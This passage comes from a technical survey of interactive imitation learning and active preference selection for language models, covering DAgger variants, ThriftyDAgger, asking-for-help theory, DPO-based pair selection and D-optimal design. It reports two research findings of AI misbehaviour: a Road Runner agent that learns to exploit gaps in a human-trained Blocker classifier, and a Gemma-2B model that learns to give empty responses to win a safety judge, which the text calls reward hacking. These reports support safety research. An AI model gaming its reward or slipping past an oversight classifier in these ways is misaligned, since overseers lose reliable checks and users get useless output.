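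The game put the kart back on the track after every fall, which doesn't happen on real roads. DAgger's guarantee is also weaker when mistakes are hard to recover from. It bounds the extra cost at roughly $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now the error rate in the learner's own states and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can always recover at a cost of 3, the bound for the 100-step example is 3. If a single mistake can ruin everything that follows, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is no better than behaviour cloning's.

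### Handing over the wheel

DAgger is also hard on the expert. In *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang and Cho (2016) point out that constant labelling exhausts people, and that they steer badly, and so give poor labels, when their steering has no effect on the car.

Zhang and Cho's method, SafeDAgger, trains a second model to predict, without asking the expert, whether the learner's steering would differ from the expert's by more than a threshold. If not, the learner drives. Otherwise the expert takes over, and only those states go into the training data. Zhang and Cho set the threshold so that about 20% of the initial examples counted as unsafe.

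In a racing simulator, even a cloned policy drove perfectly when it could hand control to the expert, which it did 7.11% of the time on empty roads and 10.81% in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the policy drove perfectly by itself. The expert was a program that could take over instantly, but people need some warning, so Zhang and Cho also trained a version that predicted the policy's difference from the expert one second ahead. It showed a similar trend.

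Distance from the expert's action is an unreliable measure of danger, though. Near a wall a small steering error can cause a crash, while in an open space a large one may do no harm. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, also found that a half-trained policy can agree with the expert by pure chance in dangerous states it knows nothing about. They therefore let the learner act only if

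$$\|\bar a-a_{\text{exp}}\|^2\le\tau\quad\text{and}\quad\sigma^2\le\chi$$

Here $a_{\text{exp}}$ is the expert's action, $\bar a$ is the average action of an ensemble of policies and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of their actions. Menda and colleagues call the first condition the discrepancy rule and the second the doubt rule. They compared the two on stabilising a simulated pendulum, with 30 repetitions of six rounds. The doubt rule alone had no failures, while the discrepancy rule alone had some at both thresholds they tried, and the stricter threshold also made learning worse. As *CubeDAgger* (2025) notes, the expert supplies an action at every step, so the combined rule doesn't reduce the expert's work.

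The doubt rule assumes that experts stay well away from danger, so unfamiliar states are the most likely to be dangerous. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that this conflates safety with familiarity. The rule fails at *bottlenecks*, where the expert must always pass close to danger, as when a robot brings a spoon to someone's mouth. The robot's training includes many demonstrations of that moment, so its doubt may be low even though a small error could hurt someone.

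### Novelty, risk and a fixed budget

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, deal with bottlenecks by giving each state two scores. Novelty is the variance among an ensemble's actions, as in the doubt rule. Risk is $1-\hat Q(s,a)$, where $\hat Q$ is a learned estimate of

$$Q(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t'\ge t}\gamma^{t'-t}\,\mathbb{1}_{\mathcal G}(s_{t'})\right]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}_{\mathcal G}$ is 1 when the robot has reached its goal, so $Q$ is the discounted probability that the current policy will succeed from here. The supervisor also sets a budget $\alpha$, the share of steps at which the robot should ask for help. The algorithm runs as follows:

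1. Clone five policies from demonstrations, and let the robot act to gather some experience of its own.
2. Train the risk estimate on the demonstrations and the robot's experience.
3. Set the novelty threshold so that a share $\alpha$ of the states the robot has visited exceed it. Do the same for risk.
4. Let the robot act. If either score exceeds its threshold, ask the person to take over.
5. Record the person's actions. Return control only when the robot's proposed action is close to theirs and the risk is below its median.
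6. After each episode, reset the thresholds, retrain the policies on all the person's actions, update the risk estimate and go back to step 4.

Step 5 uses a lower risk threshold than step 4 so that control doesn't keep switching back and forth.

Hoque and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm that had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. Training used 30 demonstrations, 10,000 further steps and a budget of 1%. The table gives averages from successful training episodes, followed by the number of successes after training, first without a person and then with one available.

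| Method | Takeovers per episode | Human actions per episode | Successes alone, out of 100 | Successes with help, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | – | – | 24 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24 | 17 |
| Person decides when to take over | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57 | 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger, novelty only | 0.99 | 7.8 | 49 | 18 |
| ThriftyDAgger, risk only | 0.79 | 35.1 | 49 | 12 |
| ThriftyDAgger, both scores | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73 | 20 |

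Using both scores clearly beat using either one, but it also produced more training data. Over all of training, the person took about 4,150 actions under the full method and about 1,700 when they chose when to take over, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra labels. The method also asked for help more often than the budget suggests, at almost 2% of steps (1.15% for novelty and 0.79% for risk), because each score had its own 1% threshold.

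Ten people then supervised three simulated robots at once while playing a memory card game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average, compared with 5.1 for the next best methods. People had to take control 7.9 times with ThriftyDAgger, compared with 22.1 with SafeDAgger, and they also did best at the card game with ThriftyDAgger.

A real surgical robot learned from camera images to route a cable around four pegs. After training in which it asked for help, it succeeded alone in 12 of 15 attempts. It succeeded in 10 when a person had decided during training when to take over, and in none when it was trained by behaviour cloning. The difference of two attempts could easily be chance, but the robot's requests seem to have been about as useful as a watching person's choices, and nobody had to watch it continuously.

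### Needless questions and missed dangers

A robot can ask for help constantly in unfamiliar but harmless states, or fail to ask in a dangerous state because its model is wrong with high confidence. A single score can't prevent both errors, as in the invented case of a household robot that carries hot soup and asks for help when its score is above 0.5.

| Situation | Novelty | Estimated risk | Needs help? | Novelty alone | Risk alone | Either score |
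|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual hallway | 0.1 | 0.1 | No | Doesn't ask | Doesn't ask | Doesn't ask |
| Hallway with a new carpet | 0.8 | 0.1 | No | Asks | Doesn't ask | Asks |
| Top of the familiar stairs | 0.1 | 0.7 | Yes | Doesn't ask | Asks | Asks |
| Unfamiliar glass door | 0.8 | 0.1 | Yes | Asks | Doesn't ask | Asks |
| Usual hallway with an invisible wet patch | 0.1 | 0.1 | Yes | Doesn't ask | Doesn't ask | Doesn't ask |

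Changing the novelty threshold doesn't help, because a threshold low enough to catch the stairs would also make the robot ask in the usual hallway. A rule based on risk alone misses the glass door, because the robot lacks the experience to estimate that risk correctly. Asking when either score is high catches both dangers, but the robot must then also ask about the carpet, which has the same scores as the glass door. The wet patch has the same scores as the usual hallway, so no rule based on these scores can catch it without also asking in the hallway.

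A fixed budget can cause both errors too. With a 1% budget, each of the two scores flags about 10 of every 1,000 visited states, however dangerous they are. The robot therefore still asks when none of the states is dangerous, and misses at least 30 when 50 are. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) criticizes fixed rates for not adjusting as the agent becomes more competent. Its method learns from a person's decisions about when to intervene, and asks less often as the agent improves.

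### A person who blocks catastrophic actions

If a robot can't be trusted to ask for help, a person can check every action before it happens. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested this on three Atari games. The overseer replaced any catastrophic action with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty for proposing it. After 4.5 hours, a classifier called the Blocker, trained on the overseer's decisions, took over permanently.

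The researchers defined a catastrophe in Pong as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders as shooting one's own barriers. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games. Penalties without blocking were not enough to prevent them. In Pong, an agent that had learned to avoid the forbidden zone gradually forgot the penalty and had to enter the zone again to relearn it.

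The Blocker failed in Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level. Dying at the right moment let the agent replay part of that level, which earned more points than going on to the next one. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker presumably had too few examples from that part of the screen to recognise the danger. Deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight.

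Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting labels and retrained the Blocker. This cut the death rate from one in every 500 frames to one in every 10,000, compared with one in every 200 without oversight. The agent was in effect searching for the Blocker's errors, so a test on ordinary play would have made the Blocker look safer than it was.

Saunders and colleagues also estimated the human time needed to train a Blocker:

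$$C=t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time per label, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples needed. In Pong, the total labeling time was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. At that rate, gathering the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days.

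They suggest having agents seek out catastrophes early in training, which would lower $\rho$. (ReQueST avoids having to reach unsafe states at all by asking about imagined ones.) They also suggest calling the overseer only when the agent nears a dangerous or unfamiliar region, but the rule for when to call would need to avoid all false negatives, which is hard to achieve, as the wet patch shows.

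### What asking for help can guarantee

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives conditions under which an agent can avoid irreversible errors without asking forever. At each step, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who demonstrates what they would do. The agent's success is measured as the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. A low average risk is not enough, because a one-in-a-million risk per step leaves only a 37% chance of surviving a million steps.

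Their first result is that if the share of steps at which the agent asks for help falls towards zero, then in the worst case the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, where knowing the right action in one doesn't help the agent choose in another. The agent can't ask about most sections, so it has to guess. Each wrong guess adds a little risk, and these risks add up until a catastrophe is almost certain.

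A guarantee is possible under stronger assumptions. The main one is *local generalisation*, which says that copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is nearly as safe as asking again:

$$\left|\mu(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu(x,\pi^m(x'))\right|\le L\|x-x'\|$$

Here $\mu$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, $x$ and $x'$ are two situations and $L$ is a constant. The agent must also know a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting where no mistake is fatal. The mentor must be safe too, because the agent is guaranteed only to do almost as well as the mentor.

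The algorithm mostly follows Hedge, a standard method for favouring candidate policies that have agreed with the mentor so far. Before acting, it checks whether the mentor has ever chosen the same action in a sufficiently similar situation, and asks the mentor if not. Hedge keeps mistakes rare, and the check keeps the remaining ones from being very dangerous. Unlike ThriftyDAgger's novelty score, the check depends on the proposed action. A robot that proposes to turn left at a familiar junction will ask for help if the mentor has always turned right there.

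The guaranteed decline in questions can be extremely slow. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on the share of steps on which the robot asks a question is $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$ after $T$ steps, where $n$ is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. This bound falls to 10% after a million steps with one dimension, but only after $10^{42}$ steps with ten. It is a worst-case bound, so a real robot might ask far less often, though this isn't guaranteed.

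Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the result to agents that must also earn reward, in environments with infinitely many states and no resets. They illustrate the difficulty with two actions, one leading irreversibly to "Heaven" and the other to "Hell". An agent that can only experiment cannot safely find out which is which, but a mentor can show it. They prove that the agent's average reward can approach the mentor's while its rate of asking falls to zero. Under some earlier guarantees, an agent in Hell would count as successful because it does as well as anyone could from there. Their guarantee compares the agent with a mentor who started in the same place and may never have gone to Hell.

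Local generalisation is a demanding assumption for a real robot. If its camera can't distinguish a wet floor from a dry one, copying what the mentor did on the dry floor may be disastrous on the wet one. In the theory, the agent can also wait for the mentor's answer before it acts, but a car moving at speed can't always do that.

### Recent work on when to ask

Several recent robot methods decide when to ask for help using something other than the policy's own uncertainty. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses a separate, pretrained model to estimate from the robot's camera images how much of the task is complete. The robot asks for help when this estimate drops sharply over a short period or stops rising over a longer one. The rule doesn't need recalibrating each time the policy is retrained.

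On four simulated tasks, the rule reached a balanced accuracy of at least 0.96 at its best settings, higher than that of ThriftyDAgger and four other methods. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone.) Li and colleagues then used one group of settings on a real arm with a human operator, for tasks such as stacking blocks and taking bread out of a toaster. The rule beat the alternatives in most comparisons. However, a sharp drop in progress often means the robot has already dropped something. That is acceptable with a block, but help comes too late if the object is fragile or the damage can't be undone.

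Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, train a robot to ask when help is likely to be useful, based on how much past interventions helped. In simulations and a study with a physical robot, this reduced unnecessary alerts and supported novices better without making experts perform worse. The approach resembles a value-of-information calculation, since a request is worth little if the person can't improve the outcome. But a robot that learns from past interventions may have very few examples of rare accidents.

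Help can itself push a robot into unfamiliar states. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes how this happens with safety filters, which automatically correct a robot's actions to avoid collisions. A correction can leave the robot in a position that its training data never covered, and its performance can drop substantially. DAgger was designed to fix this kind of drift, but here a safety measure causes it. *Intervention-Robust VLA* addresses the problem by collecting more varied demonstrations, so that the robot can still do its job after a correction.

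In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second learned agent decides when to intervene, what correction to make and when to return control. A person can still take over as a backstop, but if both agents misjudge a state, the person will notice only if they are watching.

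## Choosing comparisons for language models

A language model can write thousands of responses without putting anyone at risk, so the learner can search many candidate questions before it asks any. Each question is a prompt with two responses, so the learner must choose both which prompts to use and which pair of responses to have judged. Ten responses to one prompt make 45 possible pairs. Badly chosen prompts may repeat the same topic, and a badly chosen pair may contain responses that are nearly identical or so unequal that anyone could predict which one the overseer will prefer.

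### Using the model's own probabilities as a reward

Several recent experiments use *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Under the usual RLHF penalty for moving away from a reference model, the best policy makes high-reward responses more likely than they were under that model, by an amount that depends on the reward. DPO works backwards from this and treats the change in probability as the reward:

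$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\pi_\theta$ the current model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Training puts these rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the model until the formula fits the recorded choices. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.2 and training has made one response ten times as likely as before and another one-tenth as likely. The implied reward gap is 0.92, so the model in effect predicts that people will prefer the first response 72% of the time.

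Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, used this implied gap to select questions:

1. Draw a random batch of prompts, have the current model write eight responses to each, and keep the prompts with the highest entropy.
2. Have the model write two responses to each remaining prompt.
3. Select the 128 pairs with the largest implied gap, $|\hat r(x,y_1)-\hat r(x,y_2)|$.
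4. Ask a judge which response in each pair is better.
5. Retrain the original model on all the answers so far, and go back to step 1.

In the summarisation experiments, the first step cut 8,192 prompts to 2,048. The entropy estimate for a prompt is the average of $-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over the eight responses. A response's log-probability is the sum over its tokens (words or parts of words), so long responses raise the estimate, and the rule probably favours prompts that call for long answers.

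Step 3 looks for pairs with a large gap, the opposite of near-ties. Muldrew and colleagues wanted to find pairs that the model had ranked confidently but wrongly, because DPO learns most from those. DPO scales each comparison's effect by the probability the model had given to the losing response being preferred. With a gap of 3, that weight is 0.95 if the model was wrong and 0.05 if it was right, while an exact tie always has a weight of 0.5. Going by this weight alone, pairs with a large gap are worth more than ties only if the model is wrong about more than half of them. Pairs whose responses differ a lot may also change the model more for a given weight, so the threshold could be lower.

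The judge was GPT-4, which gave the same answer more than 90% of the time when asked twice about 50 pairs. GPT-3.5 did so only about 60% of the time. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's output, averaged over nine runs. GPT-4 compared the trained model's film reviews with the untrained model's, and the trained model's summaries of Reddit posts with summaries written by people. Both models had about 0.8 billion parameters.

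| Task and number of labels | Random choice | Entropy only | Largest gap only | Entropy, then gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| Film reviews, 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries, 256 | 55% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| Summaries, 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

Entropy alone did about as well as random choice, and adding it to the gap rule didn't consistently help, so Muldrew and colleagues recommend using the gap alone. The gap rule found many confident errors. It had no lead at 128 labels, because the current model was still the reference model when those first comparisons were chosen, so every implied gap was zero. Its lead on the film reviews later fell from six points to two as the number of labels grew.

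### Random choice in 27 settings

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the two-stage rule on newer models and found no consistent advantage over random choice. Both methods had the same labelling budget and chose from responses that the current model had just written. The models were Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, which range from about 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. There were 10,000 prompts for each of three tasks, which were harmlessness, helpfulness and following general instructions.

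AI judges supplied all the labels. They were DeBERTa, a weak reward model; Skywork, a much stronger one; Beaver, a reward model trained for safety; and three versions of GPT-5. The main measure was the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the trained model's response to one from the same model before preference training. Oh and colleagues also measured the change in average accuracy on seven standard tests of general ability.

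Random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model they report, and active choice in the other 10, though many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. With a GPT-5 judge, random choice was ahead in all six combinations, by 3 to 19 points. The table shows five of the 27 combinations, with means and standard deviations over three runs. The last two columns show the change in general ability in percentage points.

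| Task and judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Ability, random | Ability, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma-2B | 55 ± 20% | 76 ± 20% | −9.55 ± 15.90 | +0.06 ± 0.36 |
| Harmlessness, Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 61 ± 3% | 62 ± 2% | +1.18 ± 0.14 | +0.29 ± 0.84 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85 ± 1% | 66 ± 1% | +0.48 ± 0.30 | +0.71 ± 0.17 |
| Instructions, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 81 ± 2% | 44 ± 34% | +1.11 ± 0.57 | −9.42 ± 18.90 |
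| Instructions, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 55 ± 0% | 49 ± 1% | +0.09 ± 0.10 | +0.05 ± 0.03 |

In the last row, the actively trained model won 49% of comparisons with the model it started from, so by this measure training did not improve it.

One cycle of choosing questions and updating the model also took about 20.2 times as long with active choice (180.93 seconds) as with random choice (8.95 seconds). The extra time brought no reliable improvement in these tests, though three more minutes of computing would be worthwhile if they saved hours of human labelling.

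Oh and colleagues suggest that random choice did well because the models had already learned most of what they needed in their original training, and because the new responses they generated were varied and relevant enough to learn from. This is similar to the explanation for CartPole, where the task was too easy for the choice of question to matter.

### Rising win rates and falling ability

A model could have a high win rate and still lose general ability. When Qwen3-1.7B learned harmlessness from DeBERTa's labels on randomly chosen comparisons, its win rate was 98%, but its general ability fell by 5.3 points. With actively chosen comparisons, its win rate was 97% and it lost 2.1 points. Some of the models trained with DeBERTa stopped answering the question they were asked. For example, one replied to a question about what naphthalene does by saying that an election hadn't been rigged.

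Gemma-2B learned from Beaver's labels to give empty responses. Its average response shrank from 206 characters to 97 after 100 training steps and to 4 after 300. By step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the win rate was above 70%. An empty response can't be harmful, which may be why a judge trained for safety preferred it. This is reward hacking, and choosing better questions can't fix it if the judge keeps giving the wrong answer.

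The same model and judge gave the clearest result in favour of active choice, in the first row of the table. Random choice lost an average of 9.55 points with a very large spread, which is consistent with one of the three runs losing about 28 points and the other two hardly changing. None of the active runs collapsed. Oh and colleagues think active choice may make training more stable when a model is prone to collapse. One possible reason is that a prompt the model always answers with silence has almost no entropy, so the rule skips it, but nobody has tested this explanation.

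Active choice didn't reliably protect against collapse. When Llama-3.2-3B learned instruction-following from DeBERTa's labels, active choice led to a collapse and random choice didn't. Average ability fell by more than nine points in six of the 27 combinations under random choice and in three under active choice, including two where it fell that far under both. With only three runs per method, a single collapse can determine which method looks safer.

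Oh and colleagues tested only models with up to 7 billion parameters and leave open whether much larger models would behave the same way. They tested one active method, with AI judges in place of people. Their results are from the end of training, and the listed settings suggest that each run had used about 10,000 labelled pairs by then. Muldrew and colleagues saw their largest gain at 256 labels, so the study could have missed an early reduction in the number of labels needed.

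### Spreading the prompts out

The rule that Oh and colleagues tested can choose many similar prompts in the same batch. In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) found that only about 70% of the prompts were unique when they selected batches by uncertainty alone. As with Clarke's large batches, the rule scores every candidate before anyone has answered, so the scores don't account for how one answer would make similar questions less useful.

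Their method, BAL-PM, adds a term for variety. It picks the question with the highest value of

$$U(x,y_1,y_2)+\beta\,H(X\cup\{x\})$$

where $U$ is the preference model's uncertainty due to lack of data, $X$ is the set of prompts already acquired, and $H$ is the entropy of that set once the new prompt joins it. ($\beta$ is simply the weight of the second term here and has nothing to do with DPO.) The method represents each prompt by the features a language model computes for it, and the entropy is high when the prompts are spread widely across those features. Adding a prompt changes $H$ immediately, without waiting for a label, so the term can prevent repetition within a batch.

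For example, suppose the learner has already picked eight prompts about cooking and two about law. Another cooking prompt would bring the entropy of the topics to 0.68 bits, and another law prompt would bring it to 0.85. If the uncertainty is 0.42 for the cooking question and 0.30 for the law question, a learner that used uncertainty alone would select cooking. With $\beta=1$, the totals are 1.10 for cooking and 1.15 for law, so BAL-PM selects law. It would select cooking if $\beta$ were below about 0.75.

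BAL-PM cut the number of labels needed by 33% in one test and 68% in another. The labels came from people, so this is better evidence about human feedback than most other results for language models. But Melo and colleagues only measured how well the preference model predicted choices. They did not use it to train a language model, so the reduction might not carry over to the finished model.

### Information about features

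Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, reduced redundancy with a method from classical statistics called *D-optimal design*. It chooses a whole batch of comparisons to maximise

$$\left|\sum_i(\phi_{i1}-\phi_{i2})(\phi_{i1}-\phi_{i2})^\top\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)\right|$$

Here $\phi_{i1}$ and $\phi_{i2}$ are the reward model's features for the two responses in pair $i$, $\hat p_i$ is the predicted probability that the first response wins, and the vertical bars denote a determinant.

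Each part of the formula discourages a different kind of wasted question. The factor $\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)$ is 0.25 for an even split and 0.09 when the model is 90% sure, so predictable comparisons count for less. Shen and colleagues compare these to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, from which we would learn little about how good either player is. Two identical responses have an exactly even predicted split, but their feature difference is zero, so they contribute nothing. This avoids the problem with identical driving clips. The determinant also penalises repetition. Suppose responses differ only in length and politeness. If every pair in the batch differs only in length, the determinant is zero because the answers would give no information about politeness.

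Shen and colleagues tested eight selection rules on harmlessness and helpfulness data, using three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round, the learner drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, searched 20,000 of the possible pairs and selected between 125 and 1,000, which an existing reward model then labelled. The researchers judged each new reward model by how well it ranked 500 responses to a test prompt and by the quality of the response it ranked first. Two versions of D-optimal design did best and were the most stable. Both beat the largest-gap rule and its opposite, which picks the pairs whose predicted outcome is closest to 50–50, and they improved further with small batches and frequent retraining.

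Every rule improved when the learner could also compare responses to different prompts. But a reward model judged the comparisons in these experiments, and it can score any two responses on the same scale. People might find many such comparisons meaningless or make them inconsistently, for example if asked whether a good recipe is better than a good apology. The gain therefore needs testing with people before anyone relies on it.

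Zhao and Jun question D-optimality because it was not designed for preferences. They report that their methods needed fewer labels than existing ones on real and synthetic data, so the best rule in Shen and colleagues' comparison may not be the best available.

### Finding confident mistakes in mathematics

CoAct, the method of Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *COACT*, deliberately looks for outliers. It trains models on mathematics and physics problems, which have definite answers, and works as follows:

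1. Have the model answer each question eight times.
2. Treat a response with the most common final answer as the better one and a response with the least common answer as the worse one.
3. Send 300 of these pairs to a judge. Half are the ones with the least agreement among the answers. The other half have high agreement but concern questions unlike those the judge has already confirmed the model got right.
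4. Use the model's own ranking as the label for the remaining high-agreement pairs.
5. Have the model write new questions similar to ones it answered correctly, and label those in the same way.
6. Retrain the model on everything and repeat.

The search for outliers in step 3 was effective. In the final round with Llama3-8B, the judge found that the model had ranked 83–87% of the outlier pairs wrongly, compared with 70–74% when the researchers instead picked the pairs with the least agreement from the same high-agreement group. Outliers can waste labels if the model can't learn from them, as with the questions about text in images, but here they exposed errors that the model would otherwise have trained on in step 4.

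The table gives the percentage of test problems that Llama3-8B solved after four rounds. The fourth row is CoAct without the model's own labels or new questions, which leaves only the judge's labels on the selected pairs.

| Method | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 34.57 | 12.07 | 9.62 |
| Entropy | 36.56 | 12.94 | 10.11 |
| Entropy, then smallest gap | 39.41 | 13.07 | 14.87 |
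| CoAct, selected pairs only | 36.38 | 11.95 | 13.53 |
| Full CoAct | 43.58 | 14.46 | 15.97 |

Full CoAct was nine points ahead of random choice on school mathematics, but its selection rule alone was ahead by less than two. On competition mathematics, selection alone was no better than random choice. The simpler rule in the third row scored higher than CoAct's selection rule on all three tests. Most of CoAct's success therefore seems to come from the extra training data.

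The CoAct paper attributes that simpler rule to Muldrew and colleagues, but its version selects the pairs with the smallest implied gap, while theirs selects the pairs with the largest. Both versions beat random choice in most of their own papers' tests, but pooled results wouldn't be evidence about a single method.

### Why the results disagree

The studies by Oh and colleagues and by Shen and colleagues both used Anthropic's harmlessness and helpfulness data and tested a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, so the choice of data is unlikely to explain their different conclusions. The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Shen and colleagues found that D-optimal design beat the largest-gap rule, and Oh and colleagues tested a method that chooses pairs by the largest gap. D-optimal design, which Oh and colleagues didn't try, might have beaten random choice in their experiments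 too.

The studies also differ in several other ways:

| Study | Candidates | Judge | Compared with | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muldrew and colleagues | 128 chosen from 2,048 or 4,000 new pairs | GPT-4 | Random choice, entropy | Win rate of the language model |
| Melo and colleagues | Existing comparisons | People | Random choice, uncertainty alone | Predictions of the preference model |
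| Shen and colleagues | 125 to 1,000 chosen from 20,000 pairs | Reward model | Seven other rules for the main version | Rankings by the reward model |
| CoAct | 300 chosen from 1,675 mathematics or 500 physics questions | GPT-5 with the correct answers | Random choice, entropy, smallest gap | Problems solved |
| Oh and colleagues | New responses to 10,000 prompts | Reward models and GPT-5 | Random choice | Win rate and general ability |

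A selection rule has much more room to improve on random choice when it can pick one pair out of 20 or more, as in Shen and colleagues' experiments, than when it must take most of the candidates. In CoAct's physics experiments, even random choice covered 60% of the questions in each round.

The measure of success probably matters as well. Ranking 500 responses correctly requires a detailed reward model, so this measure can show small improvements. Training a language model on that reward adds variation of its own, and in some of Oh and colleagues' runs a collapse obscured any effect of the questions. Shen and colleagues also had a favourable judge, since they trained one reward model to imitate another, whereas real people disagree with one another and sometimes contradict themselves.

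The benefit of selection also depends on how much room the model has to improve. On school mathematics, Qwen3-4B started at 88%, and all the methods in the CoAct study finished within 1.3 points of one another. On physics, the same model rose from 36% to 44% with random choice and to 52% with selection by entropy and then by smallest gap. These results fit Oh and colleagues' view that selection adds little for strong models, but only on tasks the model has nearly mastered. None of these studies varied the candidate pool, the judge and the task one at a time, so nobody knows how much each contributes.

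### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

Uncertainty can also decide who should answer a question. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained a fast preference model on 6,766 pairs labelled by people. When it is uncertain about a pair, their system asks DeepSeek-R1, a slower model that reasons before it answers. The score that triggers a request is

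$$u=\sqrt{1+\lambda\,\phi^\top\Sigma\,\phi}$$

where $\phi$ describes the pair, $\lambda$ is a scaling factor and $\Sigma$ is large in directions where the training data are sparse. The score therefore rises when a pair is unlike the training examples. It doesn't rise just because two responses are equally good, and a stronger judge couldn't separate those anyway.

The table compares this rule with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs to DeepSeek-R1. RewardBench and RM-Bench are sets of comparisons with known answers, and RM-Bench is designed to mislead judges that respond to style.

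| Test | Preference model alone | Share of pairs sent | Random pairs sent | Uncertain pairs sent | All pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.3% | 42.5% | 89.1% | 91.6% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 68.0% | 44.1% | 77.1% | 81.9% | 88.1% |

The combination was right on 98.3% of RewardBench's ordinary chat questions, although neither model alone did better than 96%. The uncertainty score must therefore have identified many of the pairs that the preference model got wrong and DeepSeek-R1 got right.

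Uncertain pairs took DeepSeek-R1 longer to judge, which suggests they were harder. On RM-Bench, the run with uncertain pairs took 3,007 seconds, compared with 2,615 for random pairs. Even so, on RewardBench the system reached a given accuracy faster with uncertain pairs than with random ones. Sending 274 uncertain pairs gave 89.2% accuracy in 245 seconds, while reaching about the same accuracy with random pairs took 1,270 pairs and 541 seconds.

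The benefit was smaller when Xu, Lu and colleagues used the judgements to train a language model. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers, the model's win rate was 28.1% without DeepSeek-R1's judgements. It rose to 28.5% when DeepSeek-R1 judged about 18% of the pairs, chosen at random, and to 29.8% when it judged a similar share, chosen for uncertainty. On another test, MT-Bench, choosing pairs at random worked slightly better than choosing uncertain ones at one of the three thresholds.

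This system uses each of the stronger judge's answers once, as a reward for the language model, and doesn't add them to the preference model's training data as active learning would. The choice of pairs therefore can't skew what the preference model learns, but the preference model also never improves, and the system may keep sending the same kind of pair to the judge. Xu, Lu and colleagues suggest retraining the preference model on the new answers or sending the pairs it is least certain about to people. Those pairs would be the least like the ones earlier annotators labelled, and it isn't clear that people would find them as easy to judge as a reasoning model does.

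### Do the rules pick odd responses?

Active selection might be expected to favour strange text. Melo and colleagues warn that their entropy term may favour nonsensical prompts, since gibberish is unlike anything already in the set. The novelty search in Car Racing had a similar problem when it headed for the void at the edge of the map. The largest-gap rule selects extremes, and the gap between a garbled response and a normal one could easily be large.

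Direct evidence that this happens is thin. Melo and colleagues warn of it only as a possible weakness, and the duplicates they found were not odd. The empty and irrelevant responses in Oh and colleagues' study came from models after training, and some of the collapses happened when the choice was random. Muldrew and colleagues showed that their rule finds confident errors, but a model can be confidently wrong about two readable summaries.

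These experiments also collected labels in a way that would have hidden the problem. Muldrew and colleagues told GPT-4 to choose a response even if neither was very good, and Oh and colleagues' GPT-5 judges could answer only 0 or 1. Two incomprehensible responses would still have received a label, and nothing in the training data would have marked that label as worthless. A simple test would be to give people batches chosen by each rule and at random, and compare how often they press a "can't judge" button.
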